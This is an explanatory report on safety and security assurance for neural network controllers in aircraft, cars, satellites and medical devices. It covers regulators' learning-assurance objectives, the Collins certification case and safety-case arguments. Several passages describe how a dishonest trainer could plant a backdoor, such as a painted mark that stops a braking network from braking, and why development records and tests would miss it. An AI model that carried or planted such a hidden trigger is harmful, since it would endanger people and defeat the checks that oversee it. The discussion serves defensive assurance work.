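# Safety and security assurance for neural network controllers in critical physical systems

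## Neural network controllers and what assurance means

A neural network controller is a trained neural network that sends commands to a physical machine. It takes measurements such as speed, angle or temperature, passes them through layers of multiplications and additions, and produces the next command for a motor, valve or brake. Engineers have proposed such controllers for aircraft, cars, medical devices and power systems, and have used a few outside the laboratory. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained one entirely in simulation and then used it to turn InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite, in orbit. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a neural network had steered another small satellite without human intervention.

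Assurance is the planned work that gives people justified confidence that a system meets its safety and security requirements. Aviation and other industries have assured ordinary software for decades, and much of that work depends on reading a program and connecting each part of it to a purpose. Little of a neural network can be read this way, so engineers and regulators have to decide what other evidence could justify letting one control a machine that can kill people.

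### The control loop and a braking car

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled, such as an aircraft, a car or a reactor, the plant. Its state is the list of numbers that describes its condition at one moment. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) models the plant as xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where the next state depends on the present state xₖ, the command uₖ and a disturbance wₖ, such as a gust of wind. The controller, also called a policy, is a function π that turns the state into a command, uₖ = π(xₖ). Substituting this into the plant equation and omitting the disturbance gives xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(xₖ)), the form used in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). This equation describes the closed loop, the controller and plant together, in which each command changes the state that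 the controller reads next.

The loop makes a controller harder to judge than a network that labels photographs, where a wrong label has no effect on the next photograph. A wrong command moves the machine, and the controller then has to act from the resulting state. Sometimes the next command corrects the error, but sometimes the machine drifts into states that the network did not encounter in training, where its outputs may be even worse.

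A car braking for an obstacle shows this with two numbers. The car is at distance d from a stationary obstacle and moves towards it at speed v. Every tenth of a second a neural network reads d and v and outputs a deceleration a, which the brakes deliver. Over a short time step Δt the plant follows

dₖ₊₁ = dₖ − vₖΔt

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ − aₖΔt, with aₖ = π(dₖ, vₖ)

until the car stops. The unsafe set is every state in which d is at or below zero, meaning that the car has reached the obstacle.

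Suppose the brakes can deliver at most 8 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the car then needs v²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so at a distance of 30 metres it can still stop in time. If the network commands no braking for half a second, the car covers 10 of those metres, and no later command can prevent the collision, even though d stays positive for more than another second. Safety therefore has to be checked over every sequence of states that the closed loop can produce. Checking that the car is outside the unsafe set now, or that the network's output looks sensible at a few chosen states, is not enough.

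### How a network becomes a controller

The most studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that began as a set of lookup tables. For each combination of distance, angle, speed and other variables describing an encounter between two aircraft, its designers computed in advance the expected cost of five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system looks up the current encounter and issues the advisory with the lowest expected cost. The five tables, each covering nearly 90 million encounter states, were together too large for existing avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes training small neural networks to approximate the stored costs. In simulation, the compressed system performed as well as the original tables.

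A later comparison was less reassuring. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked five of the 45 networks in the version researchers use most often against the tables, state by state. Where the table gives "clear of conflict", the networks agreed in 92 to 99 percent of states. Where the table calls for a manoeuvre, they agreed in only 57 to 70 percent. The two findings can both be true, because a simulated encounter gives the system many chances to correct an advisory, and a weak left turn in place of a strong one may do no harm. But "clear of conflict" states make up a large part of the table, so a high average can hide poor agreement in the states where an aircraft has to turn. Boniol and colleagues also showed that memory can be saved without a network, by storing the chosen advisories exactly in binary decision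 diagrams, which are graphs of yes-or-no tests that share their repeated parts.

Imitation learning trains a network to copy an expert instead of a table. The expert may be a human driver or a good but slow controller. A common choice is model predictive control, which at every step uses a model of the plant to predict the next stretch of motion and solves an optimisation problem to find the best commands. Engineers run it offline, record pairs of states and commands, and train a network to reproduce them. For the braking car, each record would hold a distance, a speed and the deceleration that the expert chose. Schoellig and colleagues give a practical reason for using the network, which is that it is often much faster than the original controller and takes the same time at every step. However, the network only approximates the expert. Even if the expert always stops the car two metres short,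 the network may sometimes brake a little late, so researchers have had to develop safety margins and corrections to allow for the difference.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. Engineers write a numerical reward, and the training program tries out commands, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the network to raise the expected total reward over time. For the car, the reward might favour a smooth, prompt stop and subtract a large penalty for a collision. Because that penalty is finite, a controller that crashes on rare occasions may still score very well if it drives better the rest of the time. In their comparison of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantee of reinforcement learning without a model of the plant as "none intrinsic".

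Both satellite controllers were trained with reinforcement learning, and both teams prepared for failures. The InnoCube network receives 39 numbers once per second and returns three torque commands for the wheels that turn the satellite. Because the simulator could not match the real satellite perfectly, Djebko and colleagues varied the simulated satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15 percent during training. They also built a "Safety Cage", which compares telemetry with fixed limits and switches the network off if the satellite behaves abnormally. On the AFRL flight, comparable watchdog and guardrail systems ran in "shadow mode", so engineers could see how the systems would have responded.

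How a controller is trained also determines what engineers can check it against. When it learns from a table or an expert, they have a reference answer for each state and can count disagreements, as Boniol and colleagues did. Reinforcement learning provides no reference answers, so engineers can judge the controller only by its score and behaviour. Guidance has so far concentrated on the easier case, where reference answers exist. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report written to inform US regulators, covers networks that learn offline from labelled examples and excludes reinforcement learning.

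### Safety and security

Safety work deals with harm from faults, mistakes and surprises, such as a worn brake, a dirty sensor or a patch of ice. Security work deals with harm from an adversary who studies the system and chooses when and how to attack. The collision may be the same in both cases, but engineers need different reasoning to justify confidence in the system, because they cannot estimate the frequency of attacks the way they estimate the frequency of brake line leaks.

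Suppose the braking network gives a badly wrong output for one combination of distance and speed in a billion. If traffic produces combinations roughly at random, the car will almost never encounter the bad one, and a safety analyst might reasonably accept the risk. But an attacker who knows the bad combination and can produce it, perhaps by feeding false readings to the distance sensor, can cause the failure at will, so the probability from the safety analysis no longer measures the danger.

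Aviation rules reflect this division of labour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular on how to show that aircraft systems are safe, asks manufacturers to consider external events such as gusts, lightning and bird strikes. Its definition of those events excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts, so a safety analysis can be thorough without considering attackers. Industry has separate documents for airworthiness security.

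A physical system needs both safety and security work, and each can interfere with the other. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, covers how to secure such systems while respecting their particular needs for performance, reliability and safety. An office can disconnect a computer it suspects has been hacked and investigate later, but nobody can safely disconnect the brakes of a moving car. Even ordinary security measures can have physical consequences. If checking that sensor messages are genuine delayed braking by half a second, the car in the example would travel an extra 10 metres before braking, the same distance as with the faulty network.

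### How much assurance aviation asks for

Aviation has the most explicit scale for how much confidence a system needs. The FAA classifies failures by their worst effect and requires those with more serious effects to be less likely. A parallel scale of design assurance levels, from A to E, sets how rigorously developers must work. A level assigned to a single item of hardware or software is called an item design assurance level (IDAL).

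| Worst effect of the failure | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Corresponding design assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion or less | A |
| Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million or less | B |
| Major: significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
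| Minor: slight loss of safety margin | about 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| No safety effect | no requirement | E |

The FAA traces the figure of one in a billion to the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. That allowed all systems together one severe accident per ten million hours. Adding up every hazard against a common total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of one per billion hours. The target therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. In addition, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however unlikely it seems. A designer who gives a neural network sole control of a vital function has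 to show how the design meets this rule before discussing failure rates.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can confirm the figure by counting failures in flight. Software adds a further difficulty. Engineers can measure how quickly relays wear out by testing other relays, but a program with a mistake in it fails whenever the same circumstances return. So does a trained network with fixed weights, since the same input gives the same output. For such errors the FAA relies on development assurance, "planned and systematic actions" showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and implementation. Manufacturers may use it where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, and the severity of a possible failure determines how rigorous they must be. Level A is in effect a judgement that a sufficiently strict process leaves few enough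 mistakes, which only indirectly supports a claim of one failure in a billion flight hours. This approach has worked well for conventional avionics, but it assumes that the process can find the mistakes.

### Where software assurance breaks down

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why that assumption is in doubt for neural networks. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, companies that would like to certify such systems, so they have little reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

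Conventional development begins with written requirements for what the system shall do. In machine learning, much of the intended behaviour is defined by the training data. If the braking network is trained on recorded stops and none of them took place on a wet road, the data doesn't show how it should brake on one, but the network will still output a number there. This gap in the data amounts to a missing requirement, and a reviewer can overlook it more easily than a blank in a document.

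Neural network controllers also lack traceability to requirements. In a hand-written braking program, a reviewer might find a line that commands full braking once d falls below the stopping distance plus a margin, and could link that line to the requirement that the car stop before the obstacle. Each ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 weights. No individual weight stands for "turn left when the intruder approaches from the right". The behaviour arises from all the weights together, so a reviewer who read every one would learn little about what the network will do.

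Code coverage also fails for neural network controllers. Under DO-178C, the standard guidance for airborne software, developers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests exercise. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains that code the tests never reach points to a missing requirement or to behaviour that nobody specified. The strictest common measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *Efficient Test Data Generation for MC/DC with OCL and Search* (2024) gives the example of the decision "X and Y", which needs tests with both true, only X true and only Y true, but not with both false. A program with many decisions needs many such tests, and an engineer must find out what the untested code is for wherever there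 is a gap in coverage.

A neural network has almost no decisions of this kind in its code. The program multiplies, adds and applies the same simple function at every neuron, whatever the input. One test can therefore reach 100 percent structural coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, and after that the measure can't be used to distinguish a careful test campaign from a careless one. *DeepXplore* (2017) found in experiments that ten randomly picked inputs executed all the code of every network in the study but activated no more than 34 percent of the neurons in any of them.

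That result suggested counting active neurons, a measure called neuron coverage, instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage distinguishes large test sets from small ones, but it is a poor guide to whether a network is safe. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) reports that testers can easily reach full neuron coverage on a network that still fails on trivial adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to produce a wrong output. The measure shows that a neuron was active at some point in testing, but very little about which combinations of neurons other inputs will activate.

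The loss matters for security as much as for safety. If a dishonest programmer added a branch to a conventional braking program that released the brakes on a secret signal, tests written from the requirements would probably never enter that branch, and coverage analysis would show it as unexplained code. A dishonest trainer could hide unwanted behaviour more easily in a network, because it needs no code of its own and can be spread over the same weights that produce the good behaviour.

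A backdoor is behaviour that someone who made or altered a network has hidden in it. It is activated by a chosen input, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network behaves as its users expect. Cryptographers have described backdoors that no efficient inspection method can find.

Because the familiar measures provide so little assurance here, the case for a neural network controller has to draw on several other kinds of evidence. Developers can present records of their data and training, and can arrange their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Mathematicians can prove properties of the network or of the whole closed loop. Test engineers can run simulations and trials, operators can log hours in service, and designers can add a simpler backup that takes over when the network misbehaves. Security researchers can test which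 attacks on a controller succeed, while cryptographic theory sets limits on what any inspection could find. Agogino and colleagues define evidence as material, together with checkable statements about it, that helps confirm that a product meets its requirements. Under that definition, strong evidence can coexist with a serious danger, because the requirements may not cover that danger.

It is therefore useful to ask what each kind of evidence would miss. A million simulated stops on dry asphalt would not show how the car brakes on a wet road. A proof that starts from the two braking equations and assumes a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared would not cover worn brakes that deliver only 5. If the car's network also read a camera image, and a mark painted on the obstacle triggered the backdoor, a simulator that never drew the mark would miss the backdoor however many stops it ran.

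## Aviation: development records and the first approvals

An aviation regulator judges avionics software largely from its developers' requirements, plans, reviews, test results and lists of errors found and corrected. These records describe how the developers made the software, and the regulator infers from them how it is likely to behave. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA agree that the usual records are not enough for a neural network, but they have taken different approaches to deciding what else to ask for.

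### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements for the whole system to the detailed design of its parts. The right arm runs up from tests of the parts to tests of the whole, and each test checks a requirement or design on the opposite arm. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, argues that existing standards fall short because development has shifted from being driven by requirements to being driven by data. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software, responded to that shift by adding a second V for the data and training, making the diagram a W.

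*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the steps with a camera system that detects other aircraft. The car that has to brake for an obstacle would go through the same steps.

Developers start with ordinary system requirements. For the car, they might require it to stop at least one metre short of a stationary obstacle whenever the brakes can physically do so, at speeds up to 40 metres per second, on dry and wet roads. The stated conditions form the operational design domain, which matters more for neural networks than for conventional software. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, EASA treats the domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Developers can't trace a given output to a requirement, so they can instead check whether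 it arose in conditions they had declared the network able to handle.

The next step is data management, in which the team collects examples, labels them and divides them into three sets. As Agogino and colleagues define them, the network learns from the training data, developers use the validation data to tune it, and they use the test data to evaluate the result. For the car, the team would check that wet roads and high speeds appear often enough among the recorded stops.

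Before training starts, the team also decides how it will measure success, which network designs it will try, how it will choose among them, and what software and hardware it will use. Deciding this in advance makes it harder to pick a measure later just because it makes the network look good. The team then alternates between training and validation until it has selected one model.

The team verifies the trained model on test data that it should not have used earlier. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set without careful control can invalidate the team's guarantees. If a team trains a hundred braking networks and submits the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck. Verification also identifies cases where the network fails, which the safety assessment has to take into account.

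The team then implements the model on the aircraft computer, which usually differs from the machines used for training. If this computer stores each weight with fewer digits, 0.1372 may become 0.137, and thousands of such changes can add up to a different command. Engineers therefore verify the network again on the new platform, checking its accuracy, running time and memory use. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to assess whether the implemented model is faithful to the trained one after integration, because examining hardware and software items separately cannot establish this.

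Two checks complete the W. An independent verification confirms that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements. Engineers then test the complete system against its original requirements. For the car, these tests would include driving it towards an obstacle.

Most of these steps evaluate the network as a function from inputs to outputs, one example at a time. Closed-loop behavior is tested mainly at the end, when the whole system runs, so assurance for a controller depends heavily on the final tests.

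### What learning assurance asks for

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the work on data, training and the trained model. It defines this as planned and systematic actions which show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors "in a data-driven learning process". The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and have "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". Generalisation is the ability to perform well on inputs not in the training data, and robustness is the ability to keep performing well under noise, disturbances and unusual conditions. The definition closely follows that of conventional development assurance, which also focuses on errors.

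EASA breaks the definition down into numbered objectives, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise. Two data-quality objectives, DM-07 and DM-08, require developers to define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, then verify their data against that definition. Developers should also document the whole path from raw data to finished model, so that if the braking network behaves oddly after delivery, an engineer can find the exact dataset and training run that produced it.

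Other objectives concern performance. Developers choose suitable measures (LM-02) and evaluate the model on independent data (LM-05). LM-04 is more demanding because it requires quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are limits on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than it did in testing.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a simple bound of this kind. Suppose engineers test the braking network on n states and count an error whenever it brakes too late. Let q be the share of errors in the test and p the share over all the states that the network will meet in service. If the engineers fixed the network before the test, and drew the test states independently from the same distribution as the states in service, then with probability at least 1 − δ

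p ≤ q + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With a million test states and δ = 0.001, the square root is about 0.0019. A network that brakes late in 0.1 percent of test states will therefore brake late in less than 0.3 percent of states in service, with 99.9 percent confidence.

This is useful, but it falls well short of what a controller needs. The bound limits an average and does not identify the bad states, which might all lie just in front of the obstacle. The assumption about the distribution is also hard to satisfy, because a controller's own commands help determine which states it meets. If the engineers took their test states from an expert's stops, and the network brakes slightly later than the expert, the car will soon be closer to the obstacle and faster than it ever was in the test data, and the bound won't apply. EASA has sponsored a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP),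 to find practical methods for assessing generalisation, data completeness and robustness.

To assess robustness, applicants have to examine the effects of noise, adverse conditions and small changes in the input. EASA is considering formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, as an acceptable way to meet some objectives.

Engineers, auditors and accident investigators need a technical explanation of how the model works, while pilots need information they can use when they have to act. If nobody can fully understand a model, EASA expects additional safety measures. It also expects the system to record data for monitoring and investigations. A controller that issues ten commands per second leaves a pilot no time to consider an explanation of each one, so the pilot would need something simpler, such as a warning that the aircraft is leaving the conditions the network was designed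 for.

The remaining objectives require developers to identify the training environment and, if they want credit for its reliability, to qualify it (LM-03). Developers must also show that converting the model for use on the aircraft did not degrade its behaviour (LM-06). If they later change the processor, they must analyse which objectives to reassess, because the earlier approval doesn't automatically carry over.

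### EASA writes the standards first

EASA has published general guidance since before its first approvals. The guidance classifies systems by how they divide work between the computer and people, on a scale that EASA (2026) presented to the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific in September. A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user and has no link to decisions. A Level 1 system assists a person who makes the decisions. A Level 2 system decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

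This scale is separate from the design assurance levels A to E, which grade the harm a failure could do. The braking network would be Level 2 with an attentive driver and Level 3 without one, but a collision could be fatal in both cases. A system that only suggests a fuel-saving altitude is Level 1, and a bad suggestion may only waste fuel.

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper, which covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. The agency describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. It can still apply those objectives to individual projects through a certification review item, a document that records how an applicant will settle a particular question. A manufacturer can therefore begin a project before the formal rules exist.

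EASA took the first step towards formal rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and EASA expects it to maintain aviation's present level of safety. It contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. It covers supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns without labels, according to EASA's announcement, reposted in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Reinforcement learning is to follow. EASA also wanted to leave room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

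The general specifications will have limited effect until EASA connects them to the rules for particular activities, such as aircraft design or air traffic management. EASA planned a second NPA in 2026 to do this. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the comment period for the first NPA had closed in March, EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and the second NPA was still to come.

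On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It makes two main additions: it covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge, and it explores Level 3 operations in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Both matter for controllers because engineers often train them by reinforcement learning and often want them to act without waiting for a person. Consultation ended on 12 August, and EASA still listed the issue as "proposed" on 5 December 2026.

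### The FAA asks about the finished model

The FAA began later, around 2021 or 2022. Its 2024 roadmap sets out a strategy for both "the safety of AI and the use of AI for safety". The agency invites companies to bring it real projects, rather than writing a general standard first, and applies existing rules wherever they work. When a project raises a new question, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper, which records the question and the agreed method of showing compliance.

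Under the roadmap, the FAA will begin with "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed after training, rather than "learning" systems, which continue to change in operation. It prefers to start with narrow, less critical functions and to gain experience on experimental aircraft, drones or cargo flights. The FAA also warns against talking about AI as if it were a person, because the people who design and build the system must remain responsible for it.

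The FAA differs most clearly from EASA in its reservations about process standards. It worries that the industry's draft standard for machine learning puts too much emphasis on how developers work and too little on evaluating what they deploy. In meetings with companies, the agency has named six characteristics of a trained model for which applicants should write requirements and provide evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them; the braking examples are this report's own.

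| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for the braking network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Difference between the network's deceleration and the expert's |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Commands on a wet road, which the domain includes, and on ice, which it doesn't |
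| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model is in use | Average error on new stops |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | A margin around each commanded deceleration |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes | Change in braking if the distance reading is wrong by 10 centimetres |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Whether the recorded stops cover all speeds and distances in the domain |

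An examiner can check most of these without relying on the developer's account of the training. Under the definition of behaviour, however, everything the network does inside its domain counts as intended, including commands that nobody wanted. Engineers would have to detect such a command through poor precision or a high expected error, and one bad state in a billion would barely change either figure.

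In practice the two regulators' requirements overlap. EASA also requires measurements of the finished model, and the FAA's first applicant had to describe how its model was trained. But a manufacturer that sells in both markets may have to prepare its evidence twice. The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), a US trade body, wants each regulator to recognise the others' safety findings, so that a company approved by one can sell in all their markets.

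### Collins Aerospace and the Recommended Cruise Level

The best-documented case under the FAA's approach is a modest Collins Aerospace function called Recommended Cruise Level. It suggests the best cruising altitude to pilots, who decide whether to follow the suggestion. An algorithm can calculate this altitude, but it takes a lot of computing, so Collins trained a compact neural network to do the job.

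Collins and the FAA chose the function because its failure would have only minor effects, which places it at design assurance level D. This let them concentrate on what evidence a neural network needs without putting anyone in much danger.

Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design and intended use, including the operational design domain. It explained where the training data came from, how engineers selected and prepared them, and which tools and settings they used in training. It also presented test results showing that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements and the criteria for an advisory function.

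The FAA examined this material within its existing certification framework and agreed with Collins on a method of compliance. An approved issue paper (special project number SP06883WI-Q) records the agreement, which applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of aircraft equipment. The FAA did not relax the rules for the network, even though it was a small part of a larger software product.

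Bezzecchi and colleagues call the project a "pathfinder" and conclude that companies can certify new machine learning algorithms under existing processes if they supply strong data and analyses. One of the three, Darren Cofer, works for Collins, so this is partly the applicant's own view. The approved issue paper nevertheless shows that the FAA will judge a neural network on the basis of a defined domain, test results and a description of the data, which companies could not be sure of before this case.

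The precedent is of limited use for controllers. A pilot can reject a poor altitude suggestion, but a controller's wrong command moves the aircraft at once. Collins also had an algorithm that gave the right answer for any test input, and reinforcement learning does not provide one. The allowed rate of catastrophic failures is also a million times lower than that of the minor failures at level D, and more test results of the same kind cannot show that a system meets the lower rate.

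Agogino and colleagues face the same difficulty. They list many kinds of evidence that a learned component needs, but deliberately leave open how much would be sufficient at a given level of criticality. The Collins case settles how much is sufficient for one function, at the lowest level that has any safety requirements.

### Where the rules stop

EASA will not initially accept machine learning in items at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its reasons are limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. The limit does not apply to level C, but it would exclude a neural network that flew an airliner by itself, since its failure could destroy the aircraft. Designers can't avoid the limit by placing the network inside a larger, less critical system, because the network has to meet the full rigour of its own assigned level.

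EASA's initial policy also accepted only offline supervised learning. Both satellite controllers described earlier would have been excluded because their developers used reinforcement learning. Later proposals would loosen this restriction. The 2025 proposal extends to unsupervised learning, and Proposed Issue 03 extends to reinforcement learning.

EASA's announcement of Issue 03 lists new techniques and more automation but no change to the exclusion of assurance levels A and B. According to mefby, the paper proposes that a system which demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than it would otherwise need. An EASA board would decide whether a system qualifies, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. This rule could make some useful systems easier to approve by requiring less rigour, but engineers would still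 lack an accepted way of showing that a neural network meets level A or B.

Level 3 automation has no person ready to step in, so failures that a pilot might have corrected can become more severe. This raises the required assurance level, bringing it closer to those that EASA excludes. The wider guidance on automation may therefore be useful mainly for functions that can fail without serious harm, unless a trusted backup can take over.

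The industry's own standard has similar limits. EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, and SAE International, a US engineering standards organisation, set up a joint committee in 2019. Its main document is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft presented in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers supervised learning with fixed models, up to level C. Developers still have to carry out a conventional hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if that assessment places the learned component above level C. The committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

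The standard is also late. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot, and in August 2025 it was aiming to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027. EASA had hoped to use the standard in its rulemaking and was concerned that it would not be ready in time.

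EASA's approvals are harder to trace. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that several manufacturers had applied and that the first formal approvals were expected by the end of 2025. In its September 2026 account for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA listed concept papers, a regulatory proposal and research, but named no approved product. An approved product may still exist, since the list covered policy work. Even so, Europe has no publicly described case like the Collins one that other applicants could study.

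Research has gone further than either regulator's approvals. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026), which researchers at GE Aerospace and GE Vernova wrote for the FAA, addresses a system at the highest design assurance level. It uses the Overarching Properties, an approach in which developers argue directly that they have defined the right function, that the product performs it, and that anything else in the product has no unacceptable effect on safety. The last claim is especially hard to argue for a neural network. Cofer (2023) included the question of how to show that training had introduced no unintended behaviour among the field's unsolved problems.

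### When someone in the process is dishonest

Development assurance relies on careful colleagues to find people's mistakes. It protects less well against someone who wants the product to fail. For example, a person who prepares the braking network's training data could secretly give it the kind of backdoor described earlier, so that the car doesn't brake when its camera detects a certain mark on the obstacle.

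Such a project could produce an excellent development record. The requirements don't cover the mark, because nobody else knows about it. The test data come from the same team and don't contain it, so the network scores well. The generalisation bound is also correct, since the mark almost never appears in ordinary traffic and adds almost nothing to the average error. When engineers move the network to the car's computer, they confirm that it behaves as it did before, which preserves the backdoor.

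The data checks offer the best chance of discovery. A reviewer might notice strange examples or labels, particularly if the reviewer is independent and examines the data directly rather than only reading a report about them. The W-shaped process includes an independent verification of data and learning, but that step is meant to confirm that the data are complete, representative and correctly used. A dataset can meet all three criteria and still contain a few harmful examples, which a reviewer who looks at a sample may never see.

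If the records trace the delivered network to a particular dataset and training run, a dishonest employee can't easily replace it afterwards without leaving a discrepancy. Investigators would also know where to start after an accident, and the prospect of discovery may deter some people. However, these records establish only that the delivered network came from the documented process. If the harm entered through the documented data, the records would be accurate and contain no discrepancy.

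The training software presents a related problem. EASA prefers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the frozen model. It considers that tools in general may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. This principle is sound when people can check the output completely, but nobody can exhaustively verify the behaviour of a trained network, and mefby reports that EASA accepts this. If an attacker had altered the training software, finding the damage would depend on tests of a model that looks normal in nearly every test.

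The FAA's emphasis on the finished model lets an examiner measure precision, error and sensitivity on fresh data without trusting anyone who took part in the training. The examiner would therefore catch a falsified test report, but would probably miss a hidden trigger, because the tests cover only inputs the examiner thinks to include, and the examiner has no reason to include the mark that activates it.

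Aviation has rules that address deliberate harm. The EU's information-security regulation, Part-IS, requires aviation organisations to manage information-security risks that could affect flight safety, and EASA lists it among the regulations connected with its AI rulemaking. Issue 02 of the concept paper also includes information security in its analysis of each application. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they protected their datasets. Such measures make it harder for outsiders to reach the data and limit how many insiders can change it, but they are less effective against an insider whose job is to change the data.

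Security standards for learned models are still incomplete. AIA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation* warned that standards bodies were developing protections against unintentional errors but not against intentional errors and attacks. It called on the working groups to include cybersecurity immediately, so that the first issue of the certification standards could support systems that are both safe and secure. The committee behind ED-324 approved a security subgroup in July 2025 but left information security outside the scope of the first issue. A separate report on information security was still a draft in early December 2026, with the same target date as the standard.

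## Safety cases and rules for cars, medical devices, nuclear plants and industrial control

Aviation regulators mostly specify in advance which records an applicant must produce. In several other industries, the manufacturer or operator writes a safety case, and reviewers judge whether it is convincing. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Engineers now write safety cases for railways, cars, nuclear plants, medical equipment and defence systems.

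### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Hawkins, an engineer at the University of York, demonstrates the method on an insulin pump. The top claim is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". The engineers must first define its terms. A design document identifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that they have reduced every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. They then choose how to argue for the claim, in this case one hazard at a time. The pump's hazard log lists three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Each becomes a smaller claim, and the engineers keep dividing claims until a test result or an analysis can support each one directly.

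Hawkins separates arguments about risk from arguments about confidence. A limit on an insulin pump's hourly dose belongs in the risk argument because it protects the patient from dangerously low blood sugar. The competence of the engineers who tested the limit only gives reviewers a reason to trust the test, so it is part of the confidence argument. When a safety case mixes the two, readers struggle to see why the pump is safe. Mixing them is very tempting with neural networks because development records like those in aviation are plentiful and mostly support confidence.

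The evidence in a safety case makes the top claim more probable but rarely proves it, so reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Suppose a neural network sets insulin doses, and its makers claim that it never commands a dangerous dose because it made no mistakes with 100,000 simulated patients. A hospital's report that the network had commanded an overdose would rebut the claim. The discovery that none of the simulated patients had kidney disease would undercut it. The network might still be safe for patients with kidney disease, but the simulation would not be evidence of that.

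A possible backdoor in the dosing network is an undercutting defeater, meaning a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the safety claim. It affects more of the evidence than most such defeaters do, because it weakens the support from every test that did not include the trigger.

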